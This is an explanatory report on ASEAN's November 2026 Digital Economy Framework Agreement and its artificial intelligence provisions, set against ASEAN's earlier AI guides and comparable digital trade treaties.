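# ASEAN's 2026 digital economy agreement and its rules on artificial intelligence

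## What is ASEAN, and what did its members sign in November 2026?

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a regional organisation of 11 states. *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation* (Pitlo, 2026) puts their combined market at 680 million people. On 14 November 2026 in Manila, ministers of the member states signed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a digital trade treaty with provisions on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of its subjects concern selling goods and services online, paying for them, and moving the necessary data between countries.

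### How ASEAN takes decisions

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok in 1967. Brunei joined in 1984, Vietnam in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in 1997, Cambodia in 1999, and Timor-Leste in October 2025, about a year before the signing. Its members differ greatly in wealth. Singapore is among the richest countries in the world, while the United Nations classes Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste as least developed countries.

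A different member chairs ASEAN each year. The Philippines held the chair in 2026 and Singapore takes it over in January 2027. Ministers handle economic matters in the ASEAN Economic Community Council. Below it, civil servants do most of the negotiating in the Senior Economic Officials Meeting. A secretariat in Jakarta, led by a secretary-general, supports this work but cannot instruct governments.

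The ASEAN Charter, the 2007 treaty that serves as the organisation's constitution, makes consultation and consensus the basic principle of decision-making. Members do not normally vote, so a single government can stop or delay a decision. The Charter also commits members to non-interference in one another's internal affairs, which leaves ASEAN bodies little room to judge how a member regulates companies or data at home.

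ASEAN also has no parliament that can pass regional law. National legislators meet in an ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding. In the European Union, by contrast, the Parliament and the Council of ministers adopted an AI Act in 2024 that applies directly in all 27 member states. If ASEAN's members want common rules with legal force, their governments have to negotiate a treaty, and each state then has to bring its own laws into line with it.

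### Treaties, guides and strategies

Governments state their intentions about AI in several kinds of document, which can be hard to tell apart in news reports. One kind is a **binding agreement**, a treaty whose obligations the parties owe one another under international law, such as ASEAN's 2019 Agreement on Electronic Commerce.

A **framework agreement** is a treaty that sets general commitments and leaves much of the detail to later work. It is binding, but a good part of its practical effect depends on what the parties do after signing. Under the ASEAN Framework Agreement on Services of 1995, for example, members spent more than two decades negotiating successive packages of commitments to open particular service industries.

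**Soft law** covers guides, roadmaps and declarations that states endorse but have no legal duty to follow. One example is the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which a company or ministry can ignore without breaching any obligation. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) lists it among several guides meant to provide a common framework for developing and using the technologies they cover responsibly.

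A **national AI strategy** is a government's published plan for AI across the country, such as Singapore's National AI Strategy 2.0 of December 2023. It is neither a law nor a treaty. A government can write one without consulting its neighbours and does not need one to sign a treaty with AI provisions, so comparisons between regions have to distinguish strategies from treaties.

### The signing in Manila

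The ministers signed DEFA on a Saturday, the day before the 49th ASEAN Summit opened. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, places the signing in Manila, which here means the wider metropolitan area. A photo caption in the Daily Tribune's *ASEAN DEFA* places that day's meeting of the Economic Community Council at the Conrad Manila, a hotel in neighbouring Pasay City. Cristina Roque, the Philippine trade secretary and chair of the council, spoke at the ceremony, and Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, took reporters' questions afterwards. Nuval (2026), in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*, reported that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines handed the signed agreement to ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, on 15 November.

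The trade ministers of all 11 ASEAN members signed the agreement at a hotel in Pasay City, according to the Philippine News Agency, the host government's news service, as cited in a Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026). The 11 include Timor-Leste and Myanmar. Cepeda refers only to "ASEAN member states" and doesn't say how many signed.

The evidence that all 11 members signed is good, though it rests on a news agency's count and not on a published list of names. Press accounts single out only two ministers, Roque and Gan. A reader might doubt Myanmar's signature in particular, because ASEAN's leaders barred the head of its military government from their summits after the coup of February 2021, and in 2023 they gave Myanmar's 2026 turn as chair to the Philippines. But Myanmar's ministers and officials kept attending ASEAN's economic meetings, so signing an economic treaty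 is consistent with how the bloc has treated the country. ASEAN (2026) had also described DEFA in May as its first "region-wide" digital economy agreement, which would not have been accurate if a member had been missing.

Reports of the signing also differ on how new the agreement is. Nuval calls it the first of its kind in the world, while CNA's headline, *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026), is narrower. CNA's wording is accurate. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed a treaty devoted to the digital economy, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, in 2020, but those three countries do not make up a region. Within ASEAN, DEFA is the first standalone and legally binding agreement on the digital economy, according to Cepeda.

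The agreement's text was not released with the news of its signing. Singapore's trade ministry had expected it to be published at the signing, but on 15 November 蕃新聞 found none of its articles on the ministry's page or in the agency reports. The first public descriptions of DEFA therefore came from officials, who had reason to emphasize the parts most attractive to business.

### What the agreement covers

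The fullest official list of the agreement's subjects has nine entries and appears in the statement ASEAN issued on 30 May 2026, at the end of the negotiations. The right-hand column below adds what officials and journalists have said to expect from each.

| Subject on ASEAN's list | What officials and journalists expect |
|---|---|
| Digital trade | Common standards for electronic invoices, contracts and customs (Pitlo) |
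| Cross-border e-commerce | Easier access for small firms to customers and online platforms in other member states (Nuval) |
| Data governance and privacy | Movement of data between countries, with safeguards (Nuval) |
| Digital identity | A way for a business to verify whom it is trading with (Cepeda) |
| Electronic payments | Smoother payment for shoppers buying abroad and between companies (Cepeda) |
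| Online safety and cybersecurity cooperation | Joint work against scams and cyber threats (Nuval) |
| Competition policy | No detail in ASEAN's statement |
| Emerging technologies such as AI | Use of AI and similar technologies to promote innovation (Nuval) |
| Digital talent mobility | No detail in ASEAN's statement |

AI thus appears as an example within one of the nine entries. 蕃新聞 compared two news agencies' reports of Roque's remarks at the ceremony, and AI appears in neither. The Philippine News Agency reported that Roque spoke of digital trade, e-commerce, data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection and cooperation on electronic waste. Bernama, the Malaysian agency, reported remarks about a common framework for e-commerce, electronic payments and data flows. Singapore's trade ministry did mention AI, as one of the newer issues that DEFA addresses alongside its rules on trade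 facilitation, payments, standards and data.

According to Cepeda, Gan said the first projects could include digital payment systems, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. All three are tools for trade between companies and their customers, and a government could build each without any policy on AI.

Several parts of the agreement also extend systems that ASEAN already has. In its May statement, ASEAN names the ASEAN Single Window, through which customs authorities exchange trade documents electronically, and the Unique Business Identification Number, a common way of identifying companies across the region.

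Journalists have mostly classified DEFA as a trade agreement. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, calls it a "digital trade pact", and Euronews' *Southeast Asian nations sign digital trade deal to ease payments* (2026) uses a similar term in its title. DEFA will operate alongside other trade agreements with digital chapters. Pitlo describes it as complementing an upgraded free trade agreement between ASEAN and China, which also covers the digital economy and was due to enter into force on 1 December 2026.

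ASEAN's officials describe DEFA in their statement as a "development and integration tool", not only a digital trade agreement. "Development" here means economic development. The officials want to narrow the gaps between richer and poorer members and bring small firms into the digital economy. The statement does not mention building or training AI systems.

Calling DEFA an agreement on AI development therefore names the treaty after a small part of it. The other outcomes that Ranosa-Joshi reports from the ministers' meetings that day were progress on a free trade agreement with Canada and talks on how to finance infrastructure, neither of which is an AI agreement.

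### From the 2019 agreement to DEFA

ASEAN was working on digital integration long before it began negotiating DEFA. *ASEAN Digital Integration Evolution of Framework Documents*, a history from ERIA, a research institute that advises ASEAN governments, starts with ASEAN Vision 2020, a statement of long-term aims that the leaders adopted in 1997. Binding rules specifically for online commerce came much later.

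These were in the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which DEFA replaces. World Trade Scanner's *ASEAN Accords Digital Integration and E-commerce* describes it as the bloc's first agreement in this field and reports a plan to sign it at a ministers' meeting in November 2018. The members completed their signatures in January 2019, but the agreement did not enter into force until December 2021 because they had to finish their domestic procedures first. It covers matters such as paperless trade, electronic signatures, consumer protection, personal data and the transfer of information across borders. It has no article on AI, and its drafters finished several years before chatbots made AI a regular subject of trade talks.

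In October 2021 ASEAN's leaders endorsed the Bandar Seri Begawan Roadmap, a non-binding schedule of digital measures for recovery from the pandemic and closer economic integration. One measure was a study of a possible digital economy framework agreement, with negotiations expected by 2025.

The governments moved faster than that and opened the talks in September 2023. The law firm Rahmat Lim noted at the time that they aimed to conclude by 2025. They came close in October 2025, when ministers, with Malaysia in the chair, announced "substantial conclusion", a term trade negotiators use when they have settled most of a text but not all of it.

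The rest took another seven months. In March 2026 Marie Sherylyn Aquia, a director in the Philippine trade department, told reporters that delegates were still negotiating several articles, according to BusinessWorld. Aquia hoped the text would be finished and legally checked by the middle of the year, after which each country would put it through its own approval process. On 7 May the economic ministers, meeting in Cebu in the Philippines, told their senior officials to resolve every open issue. The officials did so in Manila from 27 to 29 May, and ASEAN announced the end of the negotiations the next day. The members signed the agreement in November, three years and two months after the talks began.

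The reasons for the delay in the talks are only partly known. In its May statement, ASEAN did not identify the last disputed issues or the governments that disagreed over them. The closest to an official explanation is Gan's comment, reported by CNA, that the pact took several years to negotiate and reflects the members' different states of readiness. That is plausible for a group in which Singapore and Timor-Leste must accept the same text and either can refuse it, but it is also a diplomatic explanation. Differences in readiness can explain slow progress in general, but not whether the final months were spent on data, payments, AI or something else.

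Because of these differences, the agreement lets members that are ready for an initiative start it among themselves, and the others can join later. According to Cepeda, Gan told reporters that this spares the group from having to move at the pace of its slowest member. The ASEAN Charter already allows flexible participation in carrying out economic commitments, provided that all members first agree to it.

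## What had ASEAN already agreed about AI?

Before the ministers signed DEFA, ASEAN had issued five non-binding documents on AI: two guides, a roadmap, and two declarations adopted by its leaders and ministers.

| Text | Date | Who issued it | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | 2 February 2024 | Digital ministers | Mainly companies, with advice for governments |
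| Expanded Guide on generative AI | 17 January 2025 | ASEAN, through its working group on AI | Policymakers at ASEAN level |
| Responsible AI Roadmap | Covers 2025 to 2030 | Consultants, at the request of the US aid agency | Governments and ASEAN bodies |
| Declaration on the AI Safety Network | 26 October 2025 | Heads of government | Member states |
| Ha Noi Digital Declaration | 16 January 2026 | Digital ministers | Governments and ASEAN bodies |

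Most of this work took place under the digital ministers, not the economic ministers who oversaw DEFA.

### The Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

The Guide grew out of the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, a regional plan published in 2021. ASEAN (2024) traces it to the masterplan's Enabling Action 2.7, which proposed regional guidance on AI governance and ethics, so *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (Trajano, 2025) appears to be mistaken in saying that the masterplan doesn't mention AI. Singapore led the drafting. The digital ministers endorsed the Guide at their fourth meeting, which ended on 2 February 2024 (Fong, 2025, *From Paper to Practice*).

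The Guide covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict, recommend or classify, and excludes purely military uses. It is mostly for developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use. ASEAN sets out seven principles for them:

- Transparency and explainability: companies tell people when they use AI and explain how it reaches its results.
- Fairness and equity: they test their systems for bias and correct what they find.
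- Security and safety: they reduce known risks and protect the system against attack.
- Human-centricity: they design AI to benefit people and do not manipulate users.
- Privacy and data governance: they handle data lawfully and control who has access to it.
- Accountability and integrity: people in the company answer for the system's decisions.
- Robustness and reliability: the system copes with unexpected inputs and gives consistent results.

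To apply the principles, a company assesses the risk of its AI system. It defines what the system is for, then estimates how likely the system is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. Severity depends partly on how the harm would affect people's livelihoods and privacy, and on whether it could be undone. The company uses both estimates to rate the system as minimal, medium or high risk.

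The rating guides how much control people should keep. With a "human in the loop", the system only makes recommendations and a person decides. With a "human over the loop", the system acts while a person supervises and can step in. With a "human out of the loop", the system decides alone. ASEAN recommends keeping a human in the loop where both the likelihood and the severity of harm are high, and accepts minimal supervision where both are low. It also warns of "rubber stamping", when staff get so used to a system being right that they approve its errors.

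An annex restates all this as 39 questions, 23 of them about data and running the system. ASEAN adapted them from a Singaporean self-assessment guide. Companies answer them for their own use, and there is no pass mark.

The company therefore also decides how risky its own system is. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the Guide prohibits no type of AI system and does not define which systems are high-risk (One Asia Lawyers, 2026). Two companies could rate the same software differently and both be following the Guide.

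ASEAN gives governments a shorter set of recommendations. It advises them to train workers, support start-ups, fund research, promote tools for testing AI and inform the public about its risks. It also wants them to agree on ways to transfer data between countries, so that companies have more data to train AI systems.

### A bank that scores loan applicants

ASEAN says that badly managed AI could perpetuate discrimination in uses such as predicting creditworthiness, which a bank might do when people apply for loans.

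The bank would start with the risk assessment. A wrong refusal can make someone lose a home or a business, and the system may score thousands of people, so the bank would have good reason to rate it high-risk. A loan officer would then make each decision, using the score as one input and knowing which factors produced it.

The bank would also check that its training data represent the people it lends to. ASEAN advises companies to avoid basing decisions on gender or ethnicity but encourages them to use these attributes when testing the results. Without these attributes, the bank's tests could miss bias that enters through other data, such as an address in a district where most residents belong to one ethnic group. The bank would keep testing the model after launch, because its accuracy can fall as borrowers' circumstances change.

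Applicants would learn that the bank uses AI and what counted against them. One of the Guide's sample explanations fits this case: "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". Applicants could also correct wrong personal data and, if the decision was fully automated, ask for a person to review it.

The Guide sets no fine or other consequence for a bank that does none of this, and no ASEAN body supervises the bank or hears the applicant's complaint. The bank could also rate its system as low-risk and let it refuse people automatically. It would have much less freedom in the European Union, because the AI Act lists scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

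National law may still apply, so the applicant's protection depends on the country. In the Philippines, according to Trajano, automated processing of personal information requires the person's consent and must be on record with the National Privacy Commission. Vietnam has since passed an AI law. The Guide does not change such duties. Some of its advice can also become legally binding through a contract, for example if the bank requires its software supplier to disclose how it trained the model.

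### The expansion on generative AI

The 2024 Guide only briefly covered generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. It listed six risks and proposed a working group to deal with them. ASEAN's digital officials set up that group in Phnom Penh in March 2024. Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), chairs it. According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, the digital ministers widened the group's task in January 2025 to coordinating all AI initiatives in ASEAN.

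The group's supplement, the Expanded Guide, came out on 17 January 2025. In it, ASEAN (2025) takes up the six risks: convincing mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, infringement of copyright, leaks of private or confidential data, and bias inherited from training material. The recommendations cover nine areas:

- accountability
- data
- trusted development and deployment
- incident reporting
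- testing and assurance
- security
- content provenance, which means ways of tracing where an image or text came from
- research on safety and alignment
- AI for the public good

The recommendations are for ASEAN's regional policymakers and expressly exclude advice to national ones. They are "areas for ASEAN to explore", which include a common understanding of what counts as an AI incident. Another is a set of regional tests that reflect Southeast Asian languages and cultures, since a model that behaves well in English may not do so in Khmer or Lao. A third is agreement on what developers should disclose to the companies that use their models, which ASEAN compares to the ingredient label on food. These are projects for officials, and most of the document doesn't require companies to do anything differently.

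ASEAN also devotes a page to "frontier" risks, including the use of AI to build weapons, the loss of human control over AI, and self-improving systems that pursue harmful goals. It reported a broad consensus that AI at the time could not escape human control, and put the subject under "future consideration". That assessment was nearly two years old when the ministers signed DEFA. To address these risks, ASEAN proposes that member states share safety research, partly through national AI safety institutes where these exist.

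### The Responsible AI Roadmap

The roadmap is for governments, but it probably represents their views less well than the two guides, which all member states worked on. DAI, an American development contractor, produced the roadmap at the request of USAID, then the US government's aid agency, and is responsible for its contents. Access Partnership, a consultancy, provided much of the analysis.

ASEAN's roadmap contains 15 actions for the region as a whole, such as training officials, building secure platforms for sharing data and improving digital infrastructure. A further 23 actions fall into three groups, according to how ready a country is for AI:

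- "Emerging" countries write a national AI strategy, choose an agency to carry it out, teach basic digital skills and strengthen the enforcement of privacy rules.
- "Promising" countries give their AI agency the power to coordinate the government's work, help businesses adopt AI and set up a sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies can test products under a regulator's eye.
- "Advanced" countries update the AI frameworks they already have, write rules to protect groups at particular risk and develop technologies that protect privacy.

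The roadmap's aim is for governments to have the conditions for responsible AI in place by 2030. No government is liable to the others if it misses that date. Outside funding for the work became less certain in 2025, the roadmap's first year, when the US government shut down USAID.

The roadmap criticises earlier efforts for overlapping or contradictory measures, AI agencies with unclear mandates, and a tendency to favour projects that attract investors over responsible use. It was written while the DEFA talks were still under way and was meant to help bring national AI policies into line with the treaty.

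### The safety network and the Ha Noi Declaration

On 26 October 2025, at their summit in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's heads of government issued a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network. The declaration starts from a shared interest in AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had made the network one of its economic priorities, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025).

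ASEAN's AI Safety Network is meant to promote research, training and good practice, and to work with industry and foreign partners. The Khazanah Research Institute (2025), a Malaysian policy institute, says the network also aims to give the region a single voice in global talks on AI safety. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes it as supporting the working group and the senior digital officials. None of these accounts describes a power to inspect an AI system or to stop a company from releasing one.

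Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, said the ASEAN AI Safety Network would bring together all ASEAN members, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*. He expected its Kuala Lumpur office to begin work in early 2026. Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* reported on 17 January 2026 that the digital ministers had endorsed the leaders' declaration. By then the governments had agreed on the network's purpose and location, but it had produced no safety research or tests.

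The digital ministers had just held their sixth meeting, in Hanoi, where they adopted ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) on 16 January. In it they call AI "a new form of essential infrastructure" and agree to bring their AI policies closer together, with the working group leading and the safety network supporting. They also agree to share examples of AI in use and to set up sandboxes for regional problems. The declaration contains no deadlines or budgets for these plans.

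In the same declaration, the ministers adopted the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2026–2030, which is meant to guide regional cooperation and updates to national digital strategies. They also supported the DEFA negotiations, but the declaration covers DEFA and AI in separate points, neither of which mentions the other. So ten months before the signing, the ministers responsible for AI were not presenting the treaty as their means of governing AI.

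### How far governments and companies have used these texts

The Guide's clearest results are within ASEAN. It proposed a working group and a supplement on generative AI, and both existed within a year. According to IMDA, by September 2025 the group had met five times and had held a training programme for policymakers with Google and a Singaporean school of public policy.

There are fewer signs that the Guide has influenced national policy. Trajano notes that Brunei has published its own guide with the same title and a similar approach, which is good evidence of influence. Trajano also says that Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar closely follow the ASEAN guide, but this is harder to assess because Trajano cites no rule or decision in those countries that is based on it. Malaysia also has guidelines on AI governance and ethics, but the Khazanah Research Institute traces their seven principles to a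 Malaysian roadmap that began in 2021. The institute also suggested that Malaysia champion programmes to help member states put both ASEAN guides into practice, which implies that many had not fully done so in 2025.

The evidence for companies is weaker still. The Guide includes examples from Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company that tests its models against fixed benchmarks before release, and UCARE.AI, a Singaporean start-up that predicts hospital bills and can show which factors produced each estimate. But these practices were already in place when ASEAN wrote the Guide, and UCARE.AI had modelled its own on a Singaporean framework. The examples show that the advice is workable, but give little evidence of whether it changed what anyone did. Companies have no duty to report whether they follow the Guide, so its wider use is hard to measure.

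### What was left for a binding agreement

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says ASEAN needs a regional mechanism to review whether members apply the principles consistently. It warns that without follow-through, members may drift towards European, American or Chinese models of regulation. Trajano goes further and calls for more binding rules. The existing texts did not require a government that let its banks ignore the Guide to explain this to other members.

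ASEAN wanted companies to have access to more data from across the region for training AI, but it also wanted to respect each member's rules on where data may go. Guidance cannot reconcile these aims because it cannot change national law. A company that wants to move customer records from Jakarta to a data centre in Singapore, for example, still has to know whether Indonesian law allows it. A treaty can oblige a government to change its law, but before DEFA, ASEAN's members had made no binding promises to one another specifically about AI.

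## What does the agreement say about artificial intelligence?

ASEAN's governments have described DEFA's AI provisions only in general terms. The text had not been published by 15 November 2026, the day after the signing, and the official summaries don't quote any article on AI. The descriptions suggest that members promised to cooperate on AI but didn't set standards that governments or companies have to meet. Singapore's earlier digital trade agreements, whose texts are public, treat AI in much the same way.

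### What officials and analysts have described

ASEAN's May 2026 statement lists AI only as an example of an emerging technology (ASEAN, 2026). It doesn't define AI or explain what governments must do about it, and it mentions no committee on AI and no date for reviewing the provisions.

In an opinion article on the bloc's economic plans for 2026 to 2030, ASEAN (2026) expects DEFA to advance "the responsible deployment of emerging technologies" and to give its other work on AI, including the ASEAN AI Safety Network, more coherence and regional reach. The article predates the end of the negotiations, so it is evidence only of what officials wanted from the treaty.

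In its passage on DEFA, ASEAN's article refers only to the deployment of emerging technologies, meaning their use. The article mentions the region's "approach to AI development" in connection with the safety network. Nuval's summary, published the day after the signing, is also about using AI, not building it.

The most detailed account comes from the Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO), a government agency that advises Japanese companies on foreign markets. According to JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), the provisions on emerging technologies set up ways to cooperate and share good practice but "lack binding obligations". JETRO expected governments to agree on broad principles and help one another build expertise, because most ASEAN members had no AI regulation. JETRO's Japanese summary also mentions a cooperation framework for the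 ethical development of AI.

JETRO's account is imperfect evidence of the final text. Its author wrote it in November 2025, a year before the signing, when negotiators still had to settle several articles and lawyers had to check the provisions. Much of it is forecast, and JETRO expected the treaty to take effect later than Singapore's trade ministry now does. JETRO also likens DEFA's protection of source code to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a 2020 trade agreement between ASEAN and five of its trading partners, but that agreement only commits its parties to discuss source code. The author was probably working from public statements and older treaties.

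Cepeda, by contrast, writes that DEFA establishes "common rules" on five subjects, including AI. The two accounts may be compatible, because a rule that obliges governments to exchange information about AI is also a common rule. But a company might take Cepeda's sentence to mean that DEFA will regulate its AI products across the region, which no official description supports.

*ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), a note the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia wrote before the signing, is no more specific. It groups AI with financial technology and source-code protection as emerging areas that DEFA is meant to "address", but does not include AI in its list of six subjects that earlier studies had proposed for negotiation. *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism*, a World Economic Forum article republished by Vietnam's chamber of commerce (VCCI), likewise names seven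 areas in which DEFA aims to harmonise rules or standards and mentions AI separately, as something negotiators added.

The study that ASEAN's leaders used to launch the talks in 2023 already included AI under cooperation on emerging topics, one of its nine elements. Governments therefore began with cooperation in mind, which makes JETRO's reading more plausible. They could have agreed on something firmer during three years of talks, but officials have not announced any such agreement.

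People outside government had little chance to check any of this before the ministers signed. The text was not yet public in June 2026, according to an industry note on wired-gov, a British site for official and industry notices. In a 15 November report on the Daily Tribune's *DEFA* topic page, Philippine labour groups criticise the lack of transparency and ask for public consultations. Governments often keep trade texts confidential until they sign them. Here, that meant unions, companies and AI researchers could comment only on a list of subjects.

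### Why the verbs matter

A binding treaty can contain clauses that require very little. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states must carry out in good faith the treaties that bind them, but their specific obligations depend on the wording of each clause, especially its verb.

The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) between Singapore, Chile and New Zealand illustrates the difference. Each party "shall adopt or maintain" a legal framework that protects the personal information of people who trade online. "Shall" creates a duty to reach a result, so a government with no privacy law is in breach even if it did everything it could to pass one and its parliament rejected the bill.

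On AI, the same three governments "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of" ethical and governance frameworks. This best-endeavour clause requires them only to try to promote such frameworks, which is a weaker duty than trying to adopt them. If one government had no AI framework after five years, another could not establish a breach from that fact alone. It would have to show that the first had made no genuine effort, and a government whose ministry had held a consultation or published a draft would have a good defence.

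A third group of clauses uses verbs such as "recognise" and "acknowledge". These clauses record a shared view but don't require the parties to do anything. They can still have some legal effect, because the Vienna Convention requires treaties to be read in context. A tribunal interpreting an unclear rule elsewhere in the agreement could consider that the parties had recognised the importance of using AI safely.

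The strength of a clause depends on more than its verb. "Shall cooperate" is grammatically as firm as "shall adopt", but it is much harder to breach unless the clause also specifies what the cooperation must produce. A phrase such as "in accordance with their respective policies" weakens the obligation further, since each government writes its own policies. By contrast, a ban on import duties for digital transmissions, which is part of DEFA according to the note on wired-gov, leaves little room for argument because a customs authority either charges the duty or does not.

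The summaries do not give the wording needed to sort DEFA's own AI clauses in this way. When officials write that the agreement will "advance" responsible deployment or "cover" AI, they are describing it for the public, and the treaty may use quite different verbs. JETRO says the provisions lack binding obligations, but that could describe a text that mostly uses "shall endeavour", one that mostly uses "shall cooperate", or one in which the parties only recognise that AI is important.

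### The AI articles in earlier agreements

The two most comparable agreements are DEPA and the Digital Economy Agreement that Singapore and Australia signed in August 2020. Singapore is also a party to DEPA, which South Korea joined in 2024. Each agreement has a single article on AI, less than a page long, and neither defines AI.

| Strength of the clause | DEPA, Article 8.2 | Singapore-Australia agreement, Article 31 |
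|---|---|---|
| The parties "shall" | No clause of this kind | Cooperate, in line with their own policies, by sharing research and industry practice, promoting responsible use, and encouraging commercial opportunities and collaboration between researchers and industry |
| The parties "shall endeavour to" | Promote the adoption of AI governance frameworks, and take account of international principles such as explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values | Work together on AI governance frameworks in regional and international forums, and take account of international principles |
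| The parties "recognise" or "acknowledge" | AI use is spreading, governance frameworks have economic and social importance, and international alignment has benefits | AI has social and economic benefits, governance frameworks are important, and international alignment has benefits |

The Singapore-Australia article is slightly stronger because it obliges the two governments to cooperate and specifies how, but it does not set a minimum number of meetings or a budget, or require any particular result. For practical work on AI, they signed a separate memorandum of understanding in 2020, which is not legally binding.

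Both articles are mainly about making trade easier. If Singapore required companies to explain an AI system's decisions in one way and Australia in another, a software firm selling in both countries would have to prepare two sets of documents. Similar frameworks would reduce that work. The governments also refer to "trusted, safe and responsible use", but they leave each country to decide what makes an AI system safe.

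Singapore's 2022 digital agreement with the United Kingdom takes the same approach in more detail. The main commitment in its article on AI and other emerging technologies is again to make an effort rather than to achieve a particular result. The two governments recognise the value of regulating according to risk and of taking industry's own standards into account. They also list possible topics for cooperation, such as unintended bias and the transparency of algorithms.

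A government can often satisfy clauses like these with guidance it already has. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019, more than a year before it signed DEPA, so it could cite the framework under Article 8.2 from the start. If DEFA has a similar clause, ASEAN's members could cite their 2024 Guide. The clause would then bring existing guidance under a treaty without requiring anyone to change it.

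### What is new and what is familiar

DEFA differs most clearly from earlier agreements in the number and variety of countries involved. DEPA began with three small, open economies that already had much in common, and the agreement with Australia was between two rich countries. DEFA is a binding agreement that covers AI and includes all ASEAN members, even Laos and Timor-Leste, where few officials specialise in the subject. The 2019 agreement has no article on AI, so DEFA is probably the first digital economy treaty that commits most members to anything on AI, however modest.

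ASEAN classifies AI much as DEPA does. DEPA's article on AI is in a module called "Emerging Trends and Technologies", with articles on financial technology, government procurement and competition policy. ASEAN also treats AI as an emerging technology, and Rajah & Tann Asia groups it with financial technology. VCCI's article compares DEFA with both DEPA and the UK-Singapore agreement. Some borrowing is likely, because Singapore had negotiated AI articles several times by 2023 and had drafts to offer. Without DEFA's text, though, only the subject and classification can be compared, and their similarity does not show that ASEAN copied any wording.

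The official descriptions of DEFA also give no sign that negotiators updated the older approach for the AI of 2026. They contain nothing specific to chatbots, agents or AI-generated content. The governments that wrote the 2020 articles had in mind systems that classify images or predict what customers will buy. DEFA's negotiators began work ten months after the release of ChatGPT and finished when AI agents were already carrying out long tasks by themselves.

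The research institute ERIA had suggested a more ambitious treaty. Its *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* recommended including commitments on AI in DEFA and aligning the region's AI governance with global standards. Its proposals included better digital skills, help for small firms that want to adopt AI, training data that reflect the region's cultures, and sustainable infrastructure for AI. ASEAN's May 2026 statement mentions small firms and digital talent, but in connection with the digital economy in general, not as part of a programme on AI.

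Isono (2026), writing for Japan's Institute of Developing Economies in *ASEANデジタル経済枠組み協定（DEFA）の意義*, argues that ASEAN has long integrated its economies through what governments do after they sign an agreement. Counting binding commitments may therefore be the wrong way to judge an ASEAN agreement. On this view, DEFA is also valuable as a framework that encourages members to align their rules, train officials and start joint projects.

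The argument is reasonable, and ASEAN's earlier work on AI partly supports it. The 2024 Guide was not binding, but within a year it had led to a working group and a second guide. The argument is less convincing for DEFA's AI provisions, because none of the first projects that Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, suggested for the agreement was about AI. According to Cepeda, Gan's example of countries moving ahead of the rest concerned data flows in particular sectors. A group of members could probably use the same flexibility for an AI project, such as a shared test for chatbots in Southeast Asian languages, but officials have not announced one.

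### What the agreement appears to leave out

The official descriptions of DEFA do not mention any of these six measures:

- safety tests for AI systems
- limits on frontier models, meaning the most capable AI systems
- liability for harm that AI causes
- a duty to report AI incidents
- shared computing power
- funding for AI development

A summary can omit a clause, so the agreement may still contain some of the six. A summary is less likely to leave out a regional fund or a shared computing centre, which ministers would have had every reason to announce at the signing, than a short clause on exchanging information about AI failures.

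The descriptions of the agreement come closest to addressing safety testing in ASEAN's opinion article, which uses the word "responsible" but doesn't specify which tests a developer should run, what result counts as a pass or who checks it. The parties to the earlier agreements likewise promote "safe" use without requiring a test. ASEAN has placed this work in its AI Safety Network, which operates "on a voluntary and non-binding basis", according to CADE. A developer that refused to share its test results with the network would therefore not break any ASEAN rule.

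Limits on frontier models would be a much larger step. A government could ban certain abilities, require a licence above a set amount of training computation, or stop a release until the developer had fixed a fault. None of the three earlier AI articles contains such limits. Few of the companies that train the most capable models have their headquarters in Southeast Asia, so the limits would mostly work through conditions on selling models in the region. Members would have found such conditions difficult to agree on in a trade agreement meant to remove barriers to digital services.

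The descriptions of DEFA include no common rule on who is liable when an AI system causes a loss. If a Malaysian bank used a Singaporean company's model and wrongly refused a loan, the applicant might have a claim against the bank, the company or neither, depending on national law and the contract between the two firms. The descriptions do include online consumer protection, which could help a customer with a complaint about a purchase, but ASEAN has not connected that part of the agreement to AI decisions.

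The gap on incident reporting is easy to miss because DEFA covers cybersecurity. JETRO expected the cybersecurity provisions to include information sharing and cooperation during incidents. A cyber incident is usually an attack or a breach, such as the theft of customer records. An AI system can do serious harm without either, for example by giving patients the wrong dose of a medicine. Officials who share information about attacks would not necessarily hear about that error. ASEAN's 2025 guide on generative AI had proposed a common understanding of what counts as an AI incident, which members would need before they could run a reporting system.

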